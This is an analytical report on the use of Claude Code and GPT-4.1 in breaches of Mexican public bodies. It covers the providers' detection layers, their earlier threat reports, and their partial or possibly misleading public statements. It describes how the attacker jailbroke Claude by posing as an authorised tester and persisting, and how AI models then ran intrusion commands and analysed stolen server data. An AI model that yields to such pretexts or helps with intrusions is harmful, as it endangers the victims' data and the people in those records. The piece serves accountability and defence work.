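# How Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the use of Claude and ChatGPT in the Mexican government hack

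## The intrusion and the ways AI companies police misuse

In late December 2025 an unidentified attacker used two commercial AI models to help break into Mexico's federal tax authority, according to the Israeli security company Gambit Security (2026). Gambit says that by mid-February 2026 the attacker had broken into nine public bodies, including the national electoral institute and four state governments, and had copied hundreds of millions of records. One model was Anthropic's Claude, which the attacker used through Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. The other was GPT-4.1, from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The attacker's own software sent it requests through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program call a model without a person typing in a chat window.

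Both companies prohibit such use and later banned the accounts, but neither stopped the campaign, which lasted weeks. The reasons for this, and the quality of their responses, depend on what the attacker used each model for and what a provider can notice from its side.

### What the attacker took

Gambit published a first account in late February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April. *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), by another security company, SOCRadar, summarises the April report's findings for each affected body, and the middle column below follows it. The right-hand column comes from Bloomberg's updated February story, as copied in *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026) by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures.

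| Public body | What the attacker took or reached, according to Gambit | What the body told Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority (SAT) | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory entries, access to 305 servers | Found no evidence of a breach in its access logs |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records, hundreds of judicial records, thousands of staff credentials | No reply |
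| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records, millions of population-registry entries | No reply |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims, 37 database servers | Denied a breach and said only federal networks were affected |
| National electoral institute (INE) | 13,800 voter-card records, with tens of millions more estimated to be within reach | Had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months |
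| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords | No reply |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 vendor bids | Detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025 |
| Tamaulipas state government | Compromise of the system that manages staff accounts | No reply |
| Mexico City health department | Compromise of an email server | Not among the bodies named in the story |

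These are counts of records, not people. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, well below the 195 million taxpayer records. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) describes those records as covering entities as well as individuals. A civil registry holds births, marriages and deaths, so one person can have several entries. The civil-registry figure is also less certain than the table suggests. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* quotes Gambit's report as listing "295 civil records", evidently with a word missing, while SOCRadar gives about 220 million.

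In February, Gambit estimated that the attacker had stolen about 150 gigabytes of data in total. The attacker also built a live connection to the tax authority's systems that pulled current taxpayer data, and a tool that used such data to forge official tax certificates. The attacker seems to have mainly wanted government identities, though Gambit did not know in February what, if anything, had been done with them. The company did not link the intrusion to any known group and doubted that a foreign government was behind it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) calls the operation financially motivated but cites no sale or ransom demand.

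### How the attacker divided the work

The attacker typed instructions in Spanish, and Claude Code wrote scripts, ran commands on live government systems and revised its work when something failed. In its April report, Gambit counted 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led to 5,317 commands run by AI over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. Claude Code generated about 75% of the commands run remotely on the victims' machines. Gambit also recovered more than 400 attack scripts and 20 exploits, each written for a different known software flaw.

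Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that throughout the campaign Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to produce certain tools. The attacker got past these refusals by misrepresenting the work as legitimate and persisting. Getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse is known as a "jailbreak". SOCRadar reports that at the tax authority, the attacker first had working code on a live government server about 40 minutes after Claude's initial refusal.

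The attacker used GPT-4.1 for analysis. A 17,550-line program collected data from breached servers, such as running processes, settings and credentials, and sent it to the model through the API. This produced 2,597 structured reports from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers, and the attacker used their findings in new Claude sessions. Bloomberg's February story had described a hacker who turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck and asked how to move between computers, which credentials a system needed and how likely detection was. The two accounts overlap in substance but involve different products, so a provider watching for misuse would see automated API traffic in the first case and a person's chat questions in the second.

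It is harder to say how much of the intrusion to credit to AI than the 75% figure suggests. The figure covers only remote commands, and the attacker got into several victims by manual hacking, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported from Gambit's findings. Gambit Security wrote in its February press release that AI "functioned as the operational team". Trend Micro, a security company that had obtained the attacker's conversations separately, describes a more modest role for AI in *Vibe Hacking*. It says the attacker used the agent mainly as an assistant, supervised it, and interrupted when it went in the wrong direction.

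The breach of Monterrey's water utility has received the most outside analysis. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, draws on more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them AI-written attack scripts. The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Claude to map it. Without any prior briefing on industrial systems, Claude identified a server that linked the office network to the monitoring and control of water infrastructure. It rated the server a valuable target and ran automated password guesses against it. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

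SOCRadar attributes the utility's resistance to ordinary upkeep, chiefly better patching and tighter handling of credentials. Dragos likewise saw nothing new in the techniques, many of which are publicly documented. The difference was speed. In two days, Claude turned a basic program for controlling hijacked machines into one of professional quality. So Gambit's and Trend Micro's descriptions are compatible. A human chose the targets and directed the work, and a model did most of the technical labour, faster than a lone operator could have.

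### How Gambit found the records, and what it had to sell

Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to monitor hackers online when they found publicly available evidence of several attacks. One set of evidence contained long Claude conversations about breaking into Mexican government systems. The material came from servers that the attacker controlled and had failed to secure. Trend Micro also found one such server, which exposed the conversations because the attacker had badly misconfigured it.

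The record of what the attacker asked and what the models did in the Mexican hack came from outside Anthropic and OpenAI. Such evidence is rare. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign run through Claude Code by a group it calls GTG-1002 (Anthropic gives GTG numbers to groups it has caught misusing its models). The disclosure did not include the technical traces outsiders would need to check it, and Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed it for that reason.

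The research came from a company with a commercial interest in the subject. On 25 February 2026, the day Bloomberg ran the story, Gambit launched publicly after operating without publicity and announced $61 million in funding from Spark Capital, Kleiner Perkins and Cyberstarts. CTech's *Unit 8200 veterans raise $56 million for Gambit* breaks the sum into a new round of $56 million and $5 million raised a year earlier. Three veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, founded the company in 2024. Its product maps a customer's systems and backups and checks whether they would recover from an attack. Gambit presented the funding and the Mexican research in the same press release, and went straight from the breach to the argument that traditional defences are no longer enough and that organisations must invest in recovery.

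That gave Gambit a reason to stress both the scale of the damage and the part AI played, but it is not a reason to think the records are false. Two other companies have examined parts of them. Dragos worked at Gambit's invitation. Trend Micro is the better check because it reached the attacker's server independently, then used the technical traces in Gambit's later report to confirm that both companies were looking at the same operation. It counted six government entities in Mexico compromised between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, based on the conversations, and found that data theft succeeded only in some cases. The totals for stolen records depend on Gambit's count.

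### What changed between reports, and what the victims deny

Gambit has given inconsistent counts of the victims. Its February press release lists nine government institutions in the subheading but "ten government bodies and one financial institution" in the text. By April, Gambit had dropped the financial institution and one public body, leaving nine government organisations. Bloomberg had named eight of these in February; the ninth is the Mexico City health department. A financial victim is plausible, because Trend Micro reports that the same attacker also targeted private companies in finance, aviation and retail across Latin America, but it names none.

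The reported length of the campaign also changed. The first version of Bloomberg's story, reprinted as Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), has the activity starting in December and continuing for "roughly a month". The April report has it running from late December to mid-February, about seven weeks. The shorter figure may come from Gambit's press release, which says the attacker reached all the victims within a month. That measures how fast the intrusion spread, not how long it lasted. Live Science gives two and a half months, which makes sense only if it includes some of the preparation that Gambit traced back to November 2025. It also describes a small group, while the other accounts of Gambit's April report describe a single operator. The seven-week figure is the better one for judging Anthropic and OpenAI because it comes from the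 fuller report. It also means they had more time in which they might have noticed the activity.

None of the Mexican bodies that answered Bloomberg confirmed a breach, but their answers vary in how much they rule out. The water utility's answer covered only the second half of 2025, so it does not conflict with Dragos, which dates the compromise to January 2026. The tax authority, which had not yet commented when the first version of the story appeared, based its reply on a review of access logs. Those logs are weak evidence that no breach occurred, because this intruder took steps to hide traces. Gambit wrote in February that the breach of the tax authority was already public knowledge and that only the method was new. The electoral institute's denial is broader, and Gambit claims comparatively little direct theft there. Jalisco's statement that only federal networks were affected directly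 contradicts Gambit, which lists the state's database servers and reports hidden software planted across 20 state agencies.

The federal government has left the matter more open than its tax authority did. In December officials said they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, though Bloomberg could not establish a link to this attacker. By early March, Valverde reported, the anti-corruption ministry had opened several inquiries to determine whether outsiders had gained unauthorised access to the data or insiders had misused their credentials. Victims can find it hard to tell the two apart, because an outsider who logs in with a stolen staff password looks like a member of staff.

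The size of the losses therefore remains Gambit's claim, partly corroborated and partly denied. The evidence that the attacker used the models is stronger, because Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledged that the attacker had held accounts with them, though OpenAI maintained that its models had refused the prohibited requests.

### Four places to stop misuse

An AI company can interrupt misuse at four layers, each using different information, but it does not guard the networks that its customers attack.

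The model itself may refuse a request, which it learns to do in training. It sees what the user has asked and claimed and, if it is a coding agent, the output of the commands it ran, but it has little means of checking the user's claims. Much security work involves dual-use requests, which both legitimate testers and attackers would make. A request to look for weaknesses in a server, for example, can be worded the same way by either.

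Classifiers and probes also operate on individual requests, but they do not depend on the model to refuse. A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and flags or blocks prohibited ones. A probe is a small detector that checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs of misuse. Either can intervene during an exchange, even if the user has persuaded the model to comply. Both still rely mostly on the current exchange, and making them stricter produces more false positives (legitimate users or requests wrongly flagged as misuse), especially when requests are ambiguous. When Bloomberg asked about the Mexican hack, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its latest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse.

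Account review covers a longer period. Software or human investigators examine what an account has done over days or weeks, and the company can ban it. A command that looks harmless alone may look suspicious among several thousand aimed at government offices. Providers need this kind of evidence to uncover a campaign. Anthropic uncovered one this way after detecting suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, which led it to GTG-1002, a group it assessed with high confidence to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group had aimed Claude Code at roughly thirty organisations and had already got into a few. But a company can review only its own accounts, so in the Mexican hack Anthropic could not see the reports that GPT-4.1 was producing, and OpenAI could not see the commands that Claude was running.

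The remaining layer is a tip from outside, whether from a security researcher, a victim, the police or another AI company. An outsider may see evidence that no provider can, including the attacker's server, the stolen files and the traffic to both models together. Gambit had all of that. But tips tend to arrive after the damage, and they depend on somebody finding the evidence by chance. Check Point Research's review of March and April 2026 found that every AI-assisted operation it documented was discovered through the attackers' carelessness or an AI provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. If an attacker secures the server properly, only the provider's own three layers are left to detect the misuse.

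## What the companies had promised before December 2025

When the Mexican campaign began in late December 2025, Anthropic had already caught two other attackers using Claude Code to break into organisations, and had announced changes after each case. OpenAI had published reports throughout the year on accounts it had banned, and on 10 December it described how it monitored its products for hacking.

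### The extortion campaign of summer 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, published in August 2025, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money, targeting at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code searched for weak entry points, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen files. It also worked out how much to demand from each victim and wrote the ransom notes. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally passed $500,000. Anthropic labelled the operation GTG-2002.

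This is the closest precedent for the Mexican hack. One operator directed Claude Code against public bodies and other targets, stole personal records in bulk, and falsely described the work as authorised security testing.

Anthropic found the campaign through what it called "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning staff went looking for misuse instead of answering a routine alert. It did not say how long the investigation took. In November it said the findings dated from June, about two months before it made them public.

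Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical indicators with partners and authorities, and announced two new means of detection. One was a classifier tailored to this kind of activity. The other, which it did not describe, was meant to bring similar behaviour within its standard enforcement process, so that Anthropic could catch the next case without someone having to look for it. Anthropic wrote in the full report that it had begun developing the classifier, but in a shorter announcement (Anthropic, 2025) that it had already developed one. Either wording would have led a reader to expect a working classifier four months later.

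The August report also covers several other kinds of misuse, which Anthropic discovered in very different ways.

| Misuse | How Anthropic found it | How far it had gone | What Anthropic said it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion with Claude Code (GTG-2002) | Ad hoc threat hunting | At least 17 organisations in about a month | Tailored classifier and a second detection method |
| Chinese attacker targeting Vietnamese infrastructure | Ad hoc threat hunting | Nine-month campaign | Additional monitoring and new detection systems |
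| North Koreans holding remote jobs under false identities | Public reporting, then private intelligence sharing | Jobs at large US companies | Better tools for matching known indicators to account activity |
| Ransomware seller in the UK (GTG-5004) | Not stated | Active on criminal forums since at least January 2025 | New methods for detecting the upload, modification and generation of malware |
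| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio, Anthropic's automated tool for analysing usage | Samples on a public malware-scanning site within two hours of Claude writing the code | Not stated |
| North Korean malware group | Automated check on new accounts | No prompts sent | Not stated |

Anthropic's automated systems worked best when they could match an attacker to known activity. The North Korean malware group used internet addresses and domains that outside security researchers had already reported. The systems immediately banned two of its four accounts, and the group abandoned the rest. That check would not catch an attacker with no such history. The Vietnamese case gives less reason to expect that a long intrusion would be stopped. The attacker used Claude at nearly every stage for nine months, and appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers and government databases.

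### GTG-1002

Anthropic seems to have caught the espionage group GTG-1002 much sooner. Anthropic's full report on the case, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), explains that the group posed as defensive security testers. This ruse kept the group unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign, but the "sustained nature of the attack triggered detection" in mid-September. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

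Anthropic did not say in the report when the attack had started. The security training organisation SANS, in an account of a later congressional hearing, says the attack was detected within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. That account needs some caution, because SANS also repeats a rate of "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic had withdrawn a day after publishing it. Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

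Even at the lower rate, GTG-1002 was conspicuous, more so than a lone operator typing instructions would be. Its software ran several intrusions at once, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the campaign would have taken about ten people without Claude.

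In November, Anthropic said it had expanded its detection and improved its classifiers for hacking. It said it was still prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early and developing ways to investigate large distributed operations.

The case also brought Anthropic before Congress. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked the company to testify in November, and on 17 December Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for advanced risks from AI, appeared before two subcommittees. According to the hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), Graham said under oath that the group had invested significant resources in getting around Anthropic's safeguards and detection, and had succeeded for a time. Trend Micro's dating shows the Mexican attacker active ten days after the hearing.

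### What outsiders could not check

Security companies that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, so that others can search their own systems for them. The GTG-1002 disclosure included none. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn, according to CyberScoop. He said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

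The Stack, a technology news site, collected similar complaints. It contrasted Anthropic's report with an October report in which the security company Volexity included such traces for a suspected Chinese group that used language models. Without these traces in Anthropic's report, other organisations could not work out whether the same group had attacked them too, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*.

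Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open source models out of existence. His accusation was about motive and doesn't show that the attack was invented or exaggerated. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in and where the model had failed.

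Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Some defenders therefore got the information, but this does not help organisations without such an agreement or researchers who want to test Anthropic's account.

In its November report, Anthropic did not say how many attacks its classifiers missed or how long detection usually took. Readers needed both figures to judge whether it would catch the next campaign. For the Mexican case, their absence matters more than the missing indicators, because indicators mainly help to find the same attacker again and nobody has linked the Mexican attacker to GTG-1002.

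### OpenAI's rules and monitoring

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a copy dated 7 November 2025, prohibit the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious cyber activity. The changelog in the current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), shows that these rules date from 29 October 2025, when OpenAI adopted a single set for all its products and services. They therefore covered the API as well as ChatGPT.

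According to an older entry in the changelog, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022 and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations. A program like the one the Mexican attacker built to analyse stolen data therefore did not have to be registered before use, and OpenAI had to detect it while it was running.

OpenAI's threat reports give some idea of what it could notice. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes how OpenAI banned accounts belonging to fake IT workers, and *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (June 2025) describes its bans on accounts belonging to a Russian-speaking developer of Windows malware. According to the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams, covert influence campaigns and hackers.

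The October edition contains three hacking cases, involving Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-language operators. In each, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and shared indicators with partners. It wrote that its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests and that it had found no evidence that they gave attackers new offensive capabilities. The attackers mostly obtained code with legitimate uses, which they probably assembled into malware elsewhere. OpenAI called such requests a "gray zone" and said that it looked for patterns of behaviour instead of judging exchanges in isolation, to avoid disrupting ordinary users. It was therefore relying on account review to catch misuse when its models answered dual-use requests.

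OpenAI had also seen attackers spread their work across several companies' models. The Chinese-language operators asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, though OpenAI could not confirm whether they did. But in the hacking OpenAI described, people used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and develop malware, which differed from how the Mexican attacker would use GPT-4.1.

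In November, OpenAI wrote about its coding agent, Codex, in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). It said that it had introduced dedicated monitoring for hacking with an earlier model, GPT-5-Codex, that it routed suspicious activity for review, and that it had not seen a meaningful increase in large-scale abuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the new model refused every request in a set of malware tests compiled by the company's policy experts. This result is reassuring about requests recognisable as malware development, but less so about an attacker's requests that look like routine administration.

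OpenAI made the broadest commitment on 10 December, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). It said it maintained "system-wide monitoring across products that use frontier models". When activity looked unsafe, it might block the answer, pass the request to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement. Enforcement combined automated and human review and took account of severity and repeat behaviour. OpenAI had reason to be concerned, because its models' score on hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It also conceded that no system could guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severely impeding defensive work.

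OpenAI did not define "frontier models" in that post. GPT-4.1, which the attacker later used, was older than GPT-5, so it is unclear whether the monitoring covered it.

### What a reader could have expected in early December

Taken at face value, these statements gave readers fair reason to expect Anthropic to catch a campaign like the Mexican one, though not to prevent it. Anthropic had seen one person use Claude Code against government bodies about six months earlier. It had announced a classifier for that pattern and improved its classifiers again after GTG-1002. It had not promised to catch anyone within a given time, and the Vietnamese case suggested that detection could take months. Still, Anthropic had said its standard enforcement process would detect this kind of activity, in which someone uses Claude Code to break into one public body after another.

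It was fair to expect less of OpenAI. It had said that it trained its models to refuse clear abuse, reviewed suspicious patterns and banned the accounts behind them. A reader could have expected it to notice someone repeatedly asking ChatGPT for help with a break-in. Abuse was harder to recognise when an API program used GPT-4.1 to analyse server data, because a system administrator might send similar requests. Even so, thousands of such requests about one tax authority should eventually have given OpenAI a reason to look at the account.

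Neither company had offered to watch for attacks that used both their models. Both shared indicators with partners after they caught an attacker, and OpenAI worked with other AI developers on threat models and good practice through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed nonprofit. These exchanges could help link the use of Claude and GPT-4.1 in a single operation, but only after one of the companies had detected the misuse of its own model.

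## February to April 2026: bans, statements and the recovered records

Anthropic and OpenAI first commented on the Mexican campaign on 25 February 2026, when Bloomberg published its story. Gambit later dated the end of the campaign to about ten days earlier. Both companies said they had banned the attacker's accounts. Anthropic conceded that the attacker had got past Claude's refusals, while OpenAI said its tools had refused.

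The companies gave these answers to a reporter, and Bloomberg paraphrased nearly all of them. In the version that Claims Journal reprinted, the only full sentence quoted from either company is OpenAI's, about the bans. The exact wording of the rest is therefore weak evidence of what the companies said.

### Anthropic's statement

Anthropic's representative said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* goes slightly further, saying that Anthropic banned "all of the accounts involved". That presumably means only the accounts Anthropic could link to the attacker.

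When the representative said in February that Anthropic had "disrupted the activity", this may have meant the ban itself, not a separate step taken while the attacker was at work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report published in September 2026, defines "disrupted" that way for its weapons cases, where it means that the company banned every account it could link to the actor, which shut down the operation.

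The representative also conceded that the hacker had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked, but said Claude still refused some demands after the campaign began. Outside evidence supports both points. Gambit gave Bloomberg a transcript in which Claude objected to instructions to delete logs and hide command history, calling them red flags. Gambit's April report records refusals throughout the campaign.

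Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), another security company's analysis of files from the attacker's server, differs slightly from Gambit's account. It says Claude refused at first, citing safety policies, but became a dependable tool once the attacker's persistence overcame its refusals. Gambit's version is probably the better guide to the whole campaign, because Gambit's records run to mid-February and Oasis does not say when its logs end. The disagreement affects how much credit the model's training deserves, but not the outcome. Claude refused often enough for the attacker to notice, but it still ran thousands of commands on government networks.

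Anthropic's other two claims were about its safeguards in general. It said it feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude so that the model learns from them. The representative did not say what Anthropic had learned from this attacker, or when a model trained on the case would reach customers.

Anthropic's representative also said that Claude Opus 4.6 included probes that can disrupt misuse, but did not say which Claude models the attacker had used. The statement therefore does not show whether Anthropic had since fixed the problem. If the attacker used only older models without probes, the new safeguard was untested against this kind of campaign. If the attacker had moved to Opus 4.6 before mid-February, the probes were running and did not stop the campaign.

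### What both companies left out

Some basic facts are missing from both statements.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | What other evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it ban the accounts? | Gave no date | Gave no date | By 25 February at the latest |
| How many accounts were there? | Gave no number | Gave no number | More than one at each company, since both used the plural |
| Who noticed the attacker first? | Said it investigated Gambit's claims | Said it had identified the attempts, and thanked Gambit for its outreach | Probably Gambit in Anthropic's case; unclear in OpenAI's |
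| What ended the campaign? | Said it disrupted the activity | Made no claim | The campaign ended in mid-February, by Gambit's dating |
| Did it warn the victims? | Did not say | Did not say | Several Mexican bodies told Bloomberg they had found no breach |

Anthropic's wording puts Gambit's claims before its own investigation, which suggests that Gambit noticed the attacker first. If Anthropic's monitoring had caught the attacker earlier, the company had every reason to tell Bloomberg, as it had told the public about GTG-1002. Its silence doesn't prove that Gambit was first, but it is fairly strong evidence because leaving out an earlier detection would have made Anthropic look worse. Anthropic also sometimes acknowledges outside help. In September it credited a research group's tip for exposing one influence operation and a tip from OpenAI for exposing another.

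OpenAI's answer is less clear about when it found the hacker's attempts. It said it "had identified" them, which could mean that its systems flagged them in January or that its staff found them after Gambit contacted the company. OpenAI also thanked Gambit, which shows that the tip arrived before the story ran but not whether OpenAI already knew about the attempts.

Neither company said when it banned the accounts, so it is unclear whether the bans ended the campaign. Anthropic's ban could have done so only if the company acted at least a week and a half before Bloomberg published. That is possible, since Gambit had to work through the conversations and approach both companies, and Anthropic then had to investigate. If the ban did end the campaign, an outside tip led Anthropic to cut off a live intrusion, late but usefully. But the attacker may already have finished, or stopped after noticing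 that outsiders could read the server. Anthropic would then have closed idle accounts, which did nothing for the Mexican institutions and at most made the attacker's next job harder.

There are signs that whoever controlled the attacker's server remained active after the bans. Oasis Security published the internet address of the server where it found the Claude logs. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the same address in its analysis of a set of intrusions it tracks as CL-CRI-1131. It also lists a digital certificate, which a server needs for encrypted connections, issued for that address on 27 February, two days after the companies announced their bans. Two more certificates were issued for a different server on 20 April and 19 June.

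This evidence is limited because a rented server's address can pass to another customer, and a certificate doesn't show whether its owner still had access to Claude or GPT-4.1. But Unit 42 also cites Gambit's report on Mexico alongside one by another security company, CloudSEK, on activity from June 2026, and says the reports describe attackers using several models, including those two. The February bans therefore may not have stopped the attacker. Banned users often regain access, and Anthropic says in its September report that one operator it had banned was back within days.

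Neither statement, as Bloomberg reported it, mentions any warning to the Mexican bodies. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations after GTG-1002. It was well placed to do so again, because the Claude Code sessions would show which machines had responded. A list of those machines would have given the bodies that denied a breach something specific to check.

### GPT-4.1's reports and OpenAI's claim of refusal

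OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had spotted the hacker trying to use its models in ways its policies forbid, and that its tools had refused to comply. Gambit's April report is hard to reconcile with this. Gambit counted 2,597 reports that GPT-4.1 returned through the API, or between eight and nine for each server analysed, and the attacker fed them to Claude. If that count is even roughly right, GPT-4.1 answered a great many requests that helped the break-in.

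Both accounts could be true if they concern different products. Bloomberg's story described a hacker asking ChatGPT for advice on the break-in. A chat model might well refuse such requests, and OpenAI may have been talking about those requests rather than the API traffic.

This explanation has several weaknesses. In Bloomberg's paraphrase, OpenAI refers to its "models" and "tools", which would cover the API, and OpenAI's usage policies apply to both ChatGPT and the API. Gambit also said that ChatGPT had given the attacker useful answers, so the conflict would remain even if OpenAI meant only the chat product. And OpenAI can connect ChatGPT and API accounts when it investigates, so if it looked only at chat accounts in the Mexican case, it chose to do so. OpenAI's threat report from the same month, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a romance scam, probably run from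 Cambodia, for which the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. It worked out which parts of the scam people had typed by hand and which they had automated.

It is more likely that OpenAI's models refused some requests and answered others. OpenAI said that its tools refused the attempts it had identified as violations, which does not cover requests it had not identified. Many of the requests from the attacker's program probably fell into the "gray zone" that OpenAI had described in October 2025. On this reading, the statement was true but misleading, because it left out the help the attacker got.

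OpenAI has previously reported both refusals and help in a single case. The same February report covers a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI says that its model refused, but that the user also got ChatGPT to edit status reports on similar operations. In its response to the Mexican hack, OpenAI mentioned only the refusals.

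GPT-4.1's reputation makes it more plausible that the model answered. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI released it in April 2025 without the kind of safety report it had published with earlier fine-tuned models. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells such testing, and its figure does not apply directly to the hack because the comparison did not involve stolen government data. But without a safety report from OpenAI, there was no official figure for how often the model refused abusive requests.

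Gambit had already said something close to the count of 2,597 when OpenAI spoke in February, which weakens another defence of OpenAI, that nobody had yet published the number. In Bloomberg's story, Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, says that "it produced thousands of detailed reports" with plans for which internal targets the operator should attack next and which credentials to use.

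The quotation doesn't make clear what "it" refers to. In the text that Claims Journal reprinted, the quotation comes directly after the paragraph on ChatGPT, and Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* inserts "ChatGPT" in brackets. Engadget puts the quotation next to Anthropic's reply, before its account of the attack mentions ChatGPT, so "it" seems to mean Claude. The April figures support Security Boulevard's reading, since 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1 fit "thousands of detailed reports" well.

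If Simpson did mean OpenAI's model, the claim of refusal also looks weaker because of what the reports contained. A neutral summary of a server's settings could pass for a system administrator's work, but a report that picks the next machine to attack and the password to use is much harder to mistake for anything innocent. How much the model understood about its task would depend on what the attacker's program told it, which can't be inferred from the number of reports.

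OpenAI also did not need Gambit's count to check, because the requests had gone through its own API, under accounts it could examine once it knew whose they were. So the defence depends on how far OpenAI had looked by 25 February. It may have found the chat accounts quickly and the API account later, or it may never have linked the API account to the attacker. In either case, it could have corrected or expanded its statement after 10 April.

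Most of the evidence against OpenAI's claim comes from one source, Gambit. Oasis Security, which examined the attacker's server independently, supports the account of Claude's role but does not mention OpenAI, so it does not help settle what GPT-4.1 did. Still, Gambit's figures are specific, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the attacker held accounts. Most likely, OpenAI's models refused requests that were openly about hacking and answered most of those that the program sent.

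### The wait for the April report

Live Science dates Gambit's initial blog post to 24 February, a day before the press coverage. Gambit published its full technical report on 10 April, just over six weeks after Bloomberg's story.

Caution is the most likely reason, though this is an inference. Simpson wrote in February that recovery from the attack would take weeks to months. A detailed account of how someone had entered nine public bodies would have helped imitators while those bodies were still exposed, and some of them were denying that anything had happened. Gambit also had to reconstruct 34 sessions and more than 5,000 commands for the report. Gambit's count of victims changed in the meantime, which suggests that the analysis was unfinished in February.

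Several parties saw some of the evidence before the public did. By 25 February, Anthropic had investigated Gambit's claims and OpenAI had acknowledged Gambit's outreach. Bloomberg had at least one transcript, and Dragos, working at Gambit's invitation, had hundreds of the attacker's files. None of this establishes that Anthropic or OpenAI read the finished report before 10 April, or that Gambit gave them the full records when it first made contact. How much Gambit sent matters most for OpenAI, whose claim of refusal would be easier to excuse if it had received only a few chat exchanges.

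Oasis Security also had access to the material and published the first detailed analysis on 6 April, four days before Gambit's report. It dates the start of the intrusion to 27 December 2025, as Trend Micro does, and like Gambit's April report it describes a single attacker. It puts the stolen data at about 150 gigabytes, the figure Gambit had announced in February, but does not explain how it arrived at that number. Its logs and directory listings are better evidence than the total because they came directly from the server.

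The delay helped the AI companies, whether or not anyone intended it. Reporters questioned them in February, when the public evidence consisted of a press release, a few quotations and part of a transcript. The companies had already answered by the time the counts of prompts, commands and reports came out, and at least some of the April coverage reused those answers. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* notes that Dark Reading, a security news site, relied on Bloomberg for information about Anthropic's ban.

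### The missing first-party accounts

VPN Central also looked for a post about the case on each company's website and could not find one, so the bans were public only through the press.

OpenAI's February threat report does not cover the case either. It covers romance and recovery scams, four influence operations, and one set of accounts that sought information about people in the United States, but no break-ins. The omission means little, because the report dates from the same month as the statement and OpenAI may have finished most of it before Gambit made contact.

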